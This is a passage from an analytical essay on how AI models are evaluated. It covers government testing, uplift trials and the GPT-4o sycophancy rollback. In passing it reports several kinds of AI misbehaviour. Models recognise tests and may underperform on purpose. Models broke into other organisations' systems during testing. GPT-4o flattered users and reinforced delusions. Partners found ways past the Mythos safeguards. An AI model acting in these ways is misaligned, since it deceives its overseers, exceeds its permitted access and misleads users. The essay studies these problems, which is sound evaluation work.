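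This single number is useful for tracking how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, but it rests on the assumption that one general ability applies to every task. That assumption looks doubtful, because the table shows that V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics benchmark but did much worse on cybersecurity, where a national security agency would most want an accurate answer. The margin of error doesn't address this problem, since it covers chance in the results but not the choice of benchmarks.

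CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, because it is part of a government that wants American AI to stay ahead. It took sensible precautions, choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results, controlling how much computation the models could use, and reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, a result in DeepSeek's favour. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost, performance and security.

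The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they were modest, at one million weighted tokens for the cybersecurity tasks. The British institute used a different unit, so the two budgets can't be compared directly. Still, the British results suggest that some scores would rise with more computation. CAISI's test is therefore better evidence of which model is ahead than of the most V4 Pro could do for a determined attacker.

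### Should the tests be secret?

Outsiders can find these weaknesses because both institutes published their methods. In June 2026, however, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish again. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported the NSA's role but argued that published findings help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

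There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Companies could train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless. A realistic test of cyberattacks may use flaws or techniques that the NSA cannot reveal, and a detailed report of what worked could guide attackers. Companies may also refuse to hand over an unreleased model if they fear its details will leak.

These are reasons to hide the tasks and some of the results, but they are much weaker reasons to hide who gets early access or what happens when a company disagrees with a finding. A middle course is possible. For PortBench, CAISI kept the tasks private but published the scores, the method and the token budget. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules"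 for such an important technology. Jake Taylor, who set up the centre, wants more openness than PortBench offered. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), he argues for public, standardised tests whose results people can interpret. The DeepSeek scores are still a reason to keep at least some of the tasks private.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower complaint, which is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money. They do depend on government contracts, some of them with the very agencies whose work they would check, so they would be more independent of the companies than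 of the government. (Private auditors are a separate matter, which six companies accepted in a voluntary accord with Trump in September, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.)

CAISI continued to publish evaluations. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with the British institute, Kimi K3. The public has the least information about the American models that companies submit before release, and the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results in purchasing or other decisions. CAISI's independence also came into question in November when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That doesn't show that anyone changed a result,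 but so few results are public that outsiders would have trouble finding out.

### Licensing without a statute

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Wilson Center describes the controls as a temporary limit on non-Americans' access, imposed after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the models' safeguards. In practice, the public lost access altogether. Forlini reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

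Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners, then released it broadly in July, after the administration gave the go-ahead. OpenAI had agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, worries that a president could use this power to favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a model.

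The sequence of events supports the charge that companies are not entirely free to refuse, but it is less clear that the government was wrong to act. If partners really had found a way past the safeguards of a model that is good at hacking, waiting for Congress would have been a poor response. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. This would answer most of the objection to secrecy and still let the government act quickly, but it would also mean abandoning the idea that the system is voluntary.

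The British government argued the opposite in February 2024, under the Conservatives, saying that binding rules introduced too early could miss the real risks, become outdated quickly or hold back innovation. The Mythos tests support part of this argument. A law that named The Last Ones as the official test would have needed amending within months, and the institute says that undefended ranges will soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. However, a law could require companies to provide access and let the institute choose the tests. The risk of outdated tests is a weak argument against such a law, although complying would still take up companies' time, and they might cooperate less willingly than they do now.

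### What the tests leave out

A capability test measures whether a model can do something, often after many attempts and with expert help. Success in 3 of 10 attempts at a cyberattack is alarming, but that rate would be far too low for a payroll system. People who rely on a model at work need to know how often it gets ordinary tasks right the first time.

The tests also cover a narrow set of harms. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the executive order's classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model could pass all these tests and still give patients bad advice, or encourage a lonely user to withdraw further from other people.

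A model can also become more capable after release, as users build better tools around it, find better instructions and spend more on computation. A model that fell short of the threshold in a 30-day review could cross it a year later without any change to its weights. Testers can allow for this by setting the threshold below the level that worries them, or by testing again after release, which the CAISI agreements permit.

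Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, for instance because a simulated company has no real customers or a scenario seems too neatly arranged. This matters most when testers are judging behaviour, because a model that behaves well when it spots a test may behave differently elsewhere. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. If testers run 1,000 tests and see no misconduct, only about 200 of the tests are informative, so the 3/*n* bound rises from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. In practice, testers won't know what share of tests the model recognises. A model could also do badly on purpose in a capability test. A genuine success is harder to explain away, so Mythos Preview's completed attacks are stronger evidence than a clean record would have been.

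A review in the last 30 days before release would come too late to prevent harm that a model causes during earlier testing. Taylor notes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems during testing, in incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026. Such cases call for checks on how companies test and use models internally, like those METR carries out.

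Perhaps the largest omission is the person using the model. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus is a threat only if its explanation helps someone who could not otherwise have done it, and a score on written questions cannot show that. Researchers call this added ability "uplift" and measure it by comparing people given the model with people given only ordinary resources. The American centre is now working on this too, and NIST has published draft practices for evaluating uplift, which are open for comment until 22 February 2027.

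## Trials that test people using a model

Uplift studies use the same method as drug trials. Researchers choose at random which volunteers get the model, so the groups should be alike in other respects. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the model caused the difference.

### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

Bean and colleagues ran their trial between August and October 2024. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and did not know which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of them was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's.

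Each participant worked through up to two of ten written scenarios. One asked them to imagine being a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The team collected 600 responses from each group.

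The chatbots did not help the participants. About 43 per cent of participants chose the right level of care, with no significant difference between the control group and any chatbot group. The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 per cent of the control group would have done so.

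The models did far better alone than people did when using them, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. For naming conditions, the gap was about 60 percentage points. But an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that lists several has more chances to be right than the participants, who named only 1.33 on average. The level of care is probably the fairer comparison because it allowed only one answer. On that measure, the models alone scored 56.3 per cent, about 13 points more than the people using them.

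### Where the information was lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where things went wrong. Each figure is the percentage of cases with at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Model alone, with the full scenario | Named by the model in conversation | In the participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | under 34.5 |
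| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | under 34.5 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | under 34.5 |

On average, about 26 points were lost before the chatbot named a relevant condition. The larger loss, at least 34 points, came after the participant had the right answer on the screen.

To explain the first loss, the team read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

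Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the trial, said in the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "people struggle to get useful advice" from AI that has the medical knowledge. But the model was partly at fault here, because a doctor would have asked how quickly the pain began.

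The second loss came from choosing badly among the chatbot's suggestions. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random would have given. *But it sounded confident*, a smaller study of about 100 people, likewise concluded that users cannot be expected to spot inaccurate medical advice reliably, and that disclaimers are not a dependable safeguard.

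### Would a cheaper test have predicted this?

Developers usually rely on benchmarks or simulated users, because both are quicker than recruiting people. Bean's team tried both. For the benchmark, they used 236 medical licensing questions from MedQA about the same conditions. The models mostly reached the 60 per cent pass mark, but their scores on a condition were largely unrelated to how well people did with the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the scenario right.

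GPT-4o played the patient in 300 simulated conversations. These artificial patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, nearly twice the rate of real participants, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected much better results than people achieved. The simulated patients also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. The simulation weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard when choosing a level of care, and did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, and a moderate relationship remains possible.

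One likely reason is that simulated users explain themselves too well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared them with real customers and found that 29 per cent of the customers' messages were short, against 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. The simulators also gave more specific information. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were polite about twice as often as people, though instructing them to be less polite narrowed some of the gaps. Both papers concern AI agents that carry out tasks, but a talkative, well-organised simulated patient would also save a medical chatbot from having to draw information out. Benchmarks leave out this step too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that they begin after someone has put the patient's problem into words, and a red flag may have been lost by then.

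### Newer models

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. The closest repeat is a Chinese trial that compared DeepSeek's v3 or r1 model with search engines. It aimed to recruit 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025. Syfrah (2025) reproduces the trial's registration, which describes the design but contains no results. Each participant read one of 48 cases and answered before and after using their assigned tool, so the researchers can measure how much each person improved.

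The team registered the trial four months after it ended, so the registration cannot show that they chose their outcomes beforehand, as Bean's preregistration can. They also excluded search users who finished in under three minutes and chatbot users who finished in under six, so someone who took four minutes would count only in the search group. Random assignment made the groups similar, but unequal limits like these can make them different again.

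In a much larger trial, reported in *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), Google randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five chatbots, all using Gemini Flash 2.0. Four asked follow-up questions, and the fifth let the user lead the conversation. Two weeks later, participants reported any diagnosis they had received from a healthcare provider. Each of the four chatbots that asked questions included this diagnosis in its top five suggestions significantly more often than the fifth did. This supports the explanation from the Oxford transcripts and suggests that developers can recover some of the first loss by having the chatbot interview the patient.

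It does not address the second loss, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list and not what the participant concluded from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) had no such group either. It randomised 802 American adults between a chatbot designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment and a plainer one on the same model. Both clinicians and users rated the specialised chatbot higher. But clinicians' and users' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a company cannot substitute user satisfaction for expert review, or the reverse.

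Tests without human users continue to find problems in newer products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies. The test used 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer models on similar cases and attributes part of such failures to the format of the questions. Neither study measured what a frightened person would do with the product, so it is still unknown whether the gap that Bean's team measured has narrowed since 2024.

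### Loneliness over four weeks

Measuring how a chatbot affects someone's life takes more than a single session. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more emotionally engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

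People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But the participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused these outcomes. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might both talk more and feel lonelier. The paper's abstract correctly describes the result as a correlation, but the study's design doesn't support the claim in one of the paper's headings that daily use "impacts" loneliness.

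The comparison between voice and text is more reliable, though less so than it looks. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. But the assignment affected how long people chatted, with text users averaging 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice 6.16. Matching on time therefore compares unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, and loses some of the protection that randomisation provides. If longer conversations make people lonelier, matching also leaves out the harm a voice does by keeping people talking.

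Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly overall during the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. The trial can help a company choose between a voice and a text product, but a regulator would need a group without the chatbot to find out whether people are better off with the product at all.

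### Loss of skill among colonoscopists

The Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from before the detection software arrived with 648 from after, without randomisation. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the 6-point fall in adenoma detection. After statistical adjustment, exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection (odds ratio 0.69).

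The interval accounts for chance variation, but not for other changes between one season and the next. Adjustment corrects only for differences that someone recorded. An unrecorded change, such as a new referral policy, becomes part of the measured effect in a before-and-after comparison, whereas in a randomised trial it would affect both groups equally and cancel out.

The Norwegian study shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Its less experienced doctors had a detection rate of 31.9 per cent before the software was introduced and 36.3 per cent after it was removed. The increase came from a change in which doctors did the examinations, not from learning. In the figures that Pedersen and colleagues give for each doctor, three of those with lower rates did very few examinations in the last phase, while two with higher rates did more than before. If each doctor had done the same share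 of examinations as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30 per cent, slightly below the starting point.

A stronger test would randomly assign some clinics to get the software now and the rest to get it a year later, then measure how well doctors at both groups detect without the software over the same months. If detection fell by 6 points in the first group and 4 in the second, the software would account for only 2 points of the drop. The trial would need many clinics, because two small groups could easily differ by chance. The Polish result is a good reason to run such a trial, but a weak basis for telling hospitals that the software makes doctors worse.

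### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of uplift trial a government worried about biological weapons would want, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

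The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. But participants were randomised before their attendance was known, and discouraged people may drop out for different reasons in each group, so the result for all participants deserves more weight.

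The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but this does not show that the models gave no uplift. The planners had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because hardly anyone succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks put the likely benefit at 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make an enormous effect unlikely, but they do not rule out one large enough to be worrying.

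People with the models got further through almost every procedure than people without them, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Two in five of those with the models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since more skilled users or better tools could get more out of the same models.

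### What trials cost

Some of these trials are fairly inexpensive. Bean's team paid each of its 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, although the doctors, software and analysis cost more. The biology trial required far more resources. Its participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, a total of more than 22,000 hours in a fully equipped laboratory.

Time is harder to find. Each team took about eight weeks to collect its data, longer than the 30 days the American government has to examine a model under the White House's voluntary scheme. The Oxford results appeared in a journal in February 2026, 16 months after the last participant finished. During the biology trial, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, and the researchers gave the experimental group access to them. This kept the trial realistic, but the result now describes a mixture of models that nobody will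 use again.

Volunteers also tend to differ from the people regulators worry about most. In the loneliness trial, 71.5 per cent of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Even a representative sample would contain few vulnerable people, so the average outcome could improve while theirs got much worse. If one user in a hundred is at risk of serious dependence, a trial of 981 people would include about ten of them, or roughly one in each of its nine groups.

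Ethical limits make it harder to recruit more vulnerable people. Researchers cannot randomly assign someone with chest pain to consult a chatbot instead of a doctor, which is why the Oxford participants only played patients, without the fear or the pain. Testing doctors' skill raises a similar problem, because researchers have to take the software away to see what doctors can do alone, and patients may then lose a tool that helps. One compromise is to test with real patients under supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026), patients with urgent care appointments talked to Google's AMIE system before discussing its suggestions with their own provider. The system's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether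 the patients got better care than usual.

Trials that randomise individuals can also miss effects on people who don't use the product. If chatbots sent many more worried people to emergency departments, everyone would wait longer, including the control group, so comparing the groups would show no difference in waiting times. Bean's team found no significant sign that chatbot users judged their cases to be more urgent, but recommended watching for this as use grows. Researchers would have to randomise whole towns or clinics to measure effects on non-users.

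### Small trials before release, longer ones after

These costs are a reason to divide the work between two kinds of trial. Large failures are cheap to find. The number of people needed in each of two groups, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent level, is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

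With success rates of 47 and 34 per cent, close to those in the Oxford trial, a trial would need about 220 people per group. A company could recruit 440 people online in days and learn before release that its medical chatbot does worse than a search engine. To detect a difference of 3 percentage points, between 47 and 44 per cent, it would need about 4,300 people per group. A small trial should therefore be able to provide grounds for stopping a bad product, but finding no difference in one would not establish that the product is safe.

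A model may have changed by the time a trial's results arrive. This is a stronger objection to year-long trials before release than to short ones, because a company can repeat a short trial for each major version with the same control condition. The company would need new scenarios, since Bean's team has put theirs online and newer models may have been trained on them.

Slow effects have to be studied after release, when a company has enough users. It can offer a new feature to a randomly chosen half of the people who agree to take part, give it to the rest a year later, and compare the two halves in the meantime. The delay does little harm to the second half if the benefits are still unproven. Usage logs would show how much each person used the feature, but the researchers would also need to ask participants about their friendships, health and work. For a medical chatbot, the follow-up should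 track doctor visits and missed diagnoses. It should also include people who stop using the product, since they may have stopped because it harmed them.

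## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial and the only one in the loneliness trial, was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in the company's tests, but OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

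OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with a much fuller account of the training and the tests. Some employees remember the events differently, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff.

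### A reward for pleasing users

After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving the model's memory and more recent data.

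Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Suppose the main signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 10 points, and two changes each favour the flattering answer by 6. The honest answer still wins by 4 points with either change alone but loses by 2 with both, so engineers who tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong.

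### What the release tests found

OpenAI also tested the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions and tasks, covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with the model's answers on topics such as suicide and health. In what the company calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model at length to judge how it behaved.

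The last step was an A/B test, in which a company gives the new version to a small share of its users, usually chosen at random, and compares them with users who still have the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI had tried several candidate versions on users, who preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

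According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody flagged the problem, unless the company counts only formal test reports. In both accounts, people raised concerns before the release and the company gave more weight to the favourable user data.

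### From release to withdrawal

The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Almost at once, users began complaining that the model gave unearned praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had also supported delusions and destructive plans.

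OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By Tuesday 29 April free users had the old version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

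The version OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, which dated from March. The company did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. In March its leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Public complaints therefore exposed the sudden jump in flattery but had not led OpenAI to correct the lower level before it. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, when it still scored higher for sycophancy than any other OpenAI model.

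### How user approval hid the problem

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it, and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work. A test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

User approval was also part of the reward in training, helped OpenAI choose among the candidates, and was the main reason for the release. The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the training, because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. Philips had a similar problem in the MHRA's sandbox when one language model judged another's work. A larger A/B test would not have helped OpenAI, because it would only have estimated more precisely how much users liked being flattered.

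The company could have used the same live test to look for flattery. Reviewers could have counted unearned praise in a random sample of conversations from both groups, without knowing which version had written it. A/B tests are good at detecting differences between versions, but only in what the company measures.

The testers' doubts might have stopped the release if OpenAI's process had allowed it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests for faults such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it reviewed general behaviour less formally than the safety risks it tracked. It now says that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, trials with volunteers before some releases, and public notice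 of even small updates.

### Tests for flattery in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was testing its chat models in long conversations with simulated users. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes such tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. The score is the share of all the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. Earlier tests scored only the last reply, so they could miss violations before it.

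The new tests soon produced another conflict with live results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, reports that the self-harm score fell from 96.7 per cent for the previous model to 90.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This means the share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent, in a test that used deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate the disparity.

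This was a better reason than the one in April 2025, because the live check measured bad replies instead of user satisfaction. But such conversations are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A one-week experiment with 100,000 people in each group would therefore include about 150 such users per group. If the old model replied badly to 10 per cent of them and the new one to 15 per cent, OpenAI would need about 680 such users per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and so about 450,000 people in each group overall. OpenAI gives no sample size with its result, so readers can't tell whether the experiment was large enough to justify setting aside the results from the simulated conversations.

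These tests also cover only the most dangerous results of sycophancy. A model could pass them all and still call a hopeless business plan brilliant. The contents page of the August document lists no separate test for flattery, though OpenAI may run one without publishing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says an alignment evaluation can now block even internal use of a model, but none of its seven main points concerns flattery.

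Anthropic has reported on sycophancy more directly, and one of its system cards includes a section on sycophantic responses to prompts that users provided. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more inclined to be discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Companies need to measure both tendencies, because they could reduce flattery by making a model disagree with everyone. In the same assessment, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

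Testers can also get misleading results by using the wrong version of the product. Most automated tests send text to the model through an API, the connection that software developers use, while the public uses the ChatGPT app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded the conversations for problems such as sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions. The API and the chat interface gave very different results. Although the sample is small, it shows that testers should at least check their API results against the product people use.

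### How companies study their usage logs

In spring 2025, OpenAI also had users' conversations as a source of evidence. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were searching them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Companies have since begun to publish studies of such conversations.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the most detailed account of the method. The team, two of whose four members work at Anthropic, wanted to know how often conversations with Claude might undermine people's independent judgement. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small, cheap model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and left 110,233. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each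 of these from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude might lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages, and may act on them unchanged.

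To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the sampled conversations. The model described each relevant conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone at length. The researchers found that these summaries did not always match the conversations.

The human check used conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by clicking a feedback button. One person rated 50 of them on seven scales, making 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The check also contained a much higher share of severe cases than ordinary traffic, so it reveals little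 about how often the model raises a false alarm in the other 99.9 per cent of conversations.

### What Anthropic found

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the study puts severe reality distortion at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgement distortion at 1 in 2,100 and action distortion at 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those on software development. Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought.

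Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when people showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by regretting a message Claude had written for them. But people who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings. This is strong evidence against using approval to measure safety, because the people whose beliefs are most distorted may be the least likely to complain.

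The study counts conversations rather than people. Suppose every user has ten conversations a week. If severe reality distortion occurs at random, about a third of users would have at least one such conversation in a year (1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^520 ≈ 0.33). If it always affects the same people, one user in 1,300 could account for all of it. A company would respond very differently in these two cases, but the study couldn't distinguish them because it examined each conversation in isolation.

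### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI instead counted people, and estimated that about 0.07 per cent of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

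That number is sensitive to small errors. Suppose the true share is 0.05 per cent, and the classifier finds 80 per cent of these people but also wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 per cent of users, and more than four in ten of them would be false alarms. If it still found 80 per cent but raised no false alarms, flagging 0.07 per cent would imply a true share of almost 0.09 per cent, or 700,000 people. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

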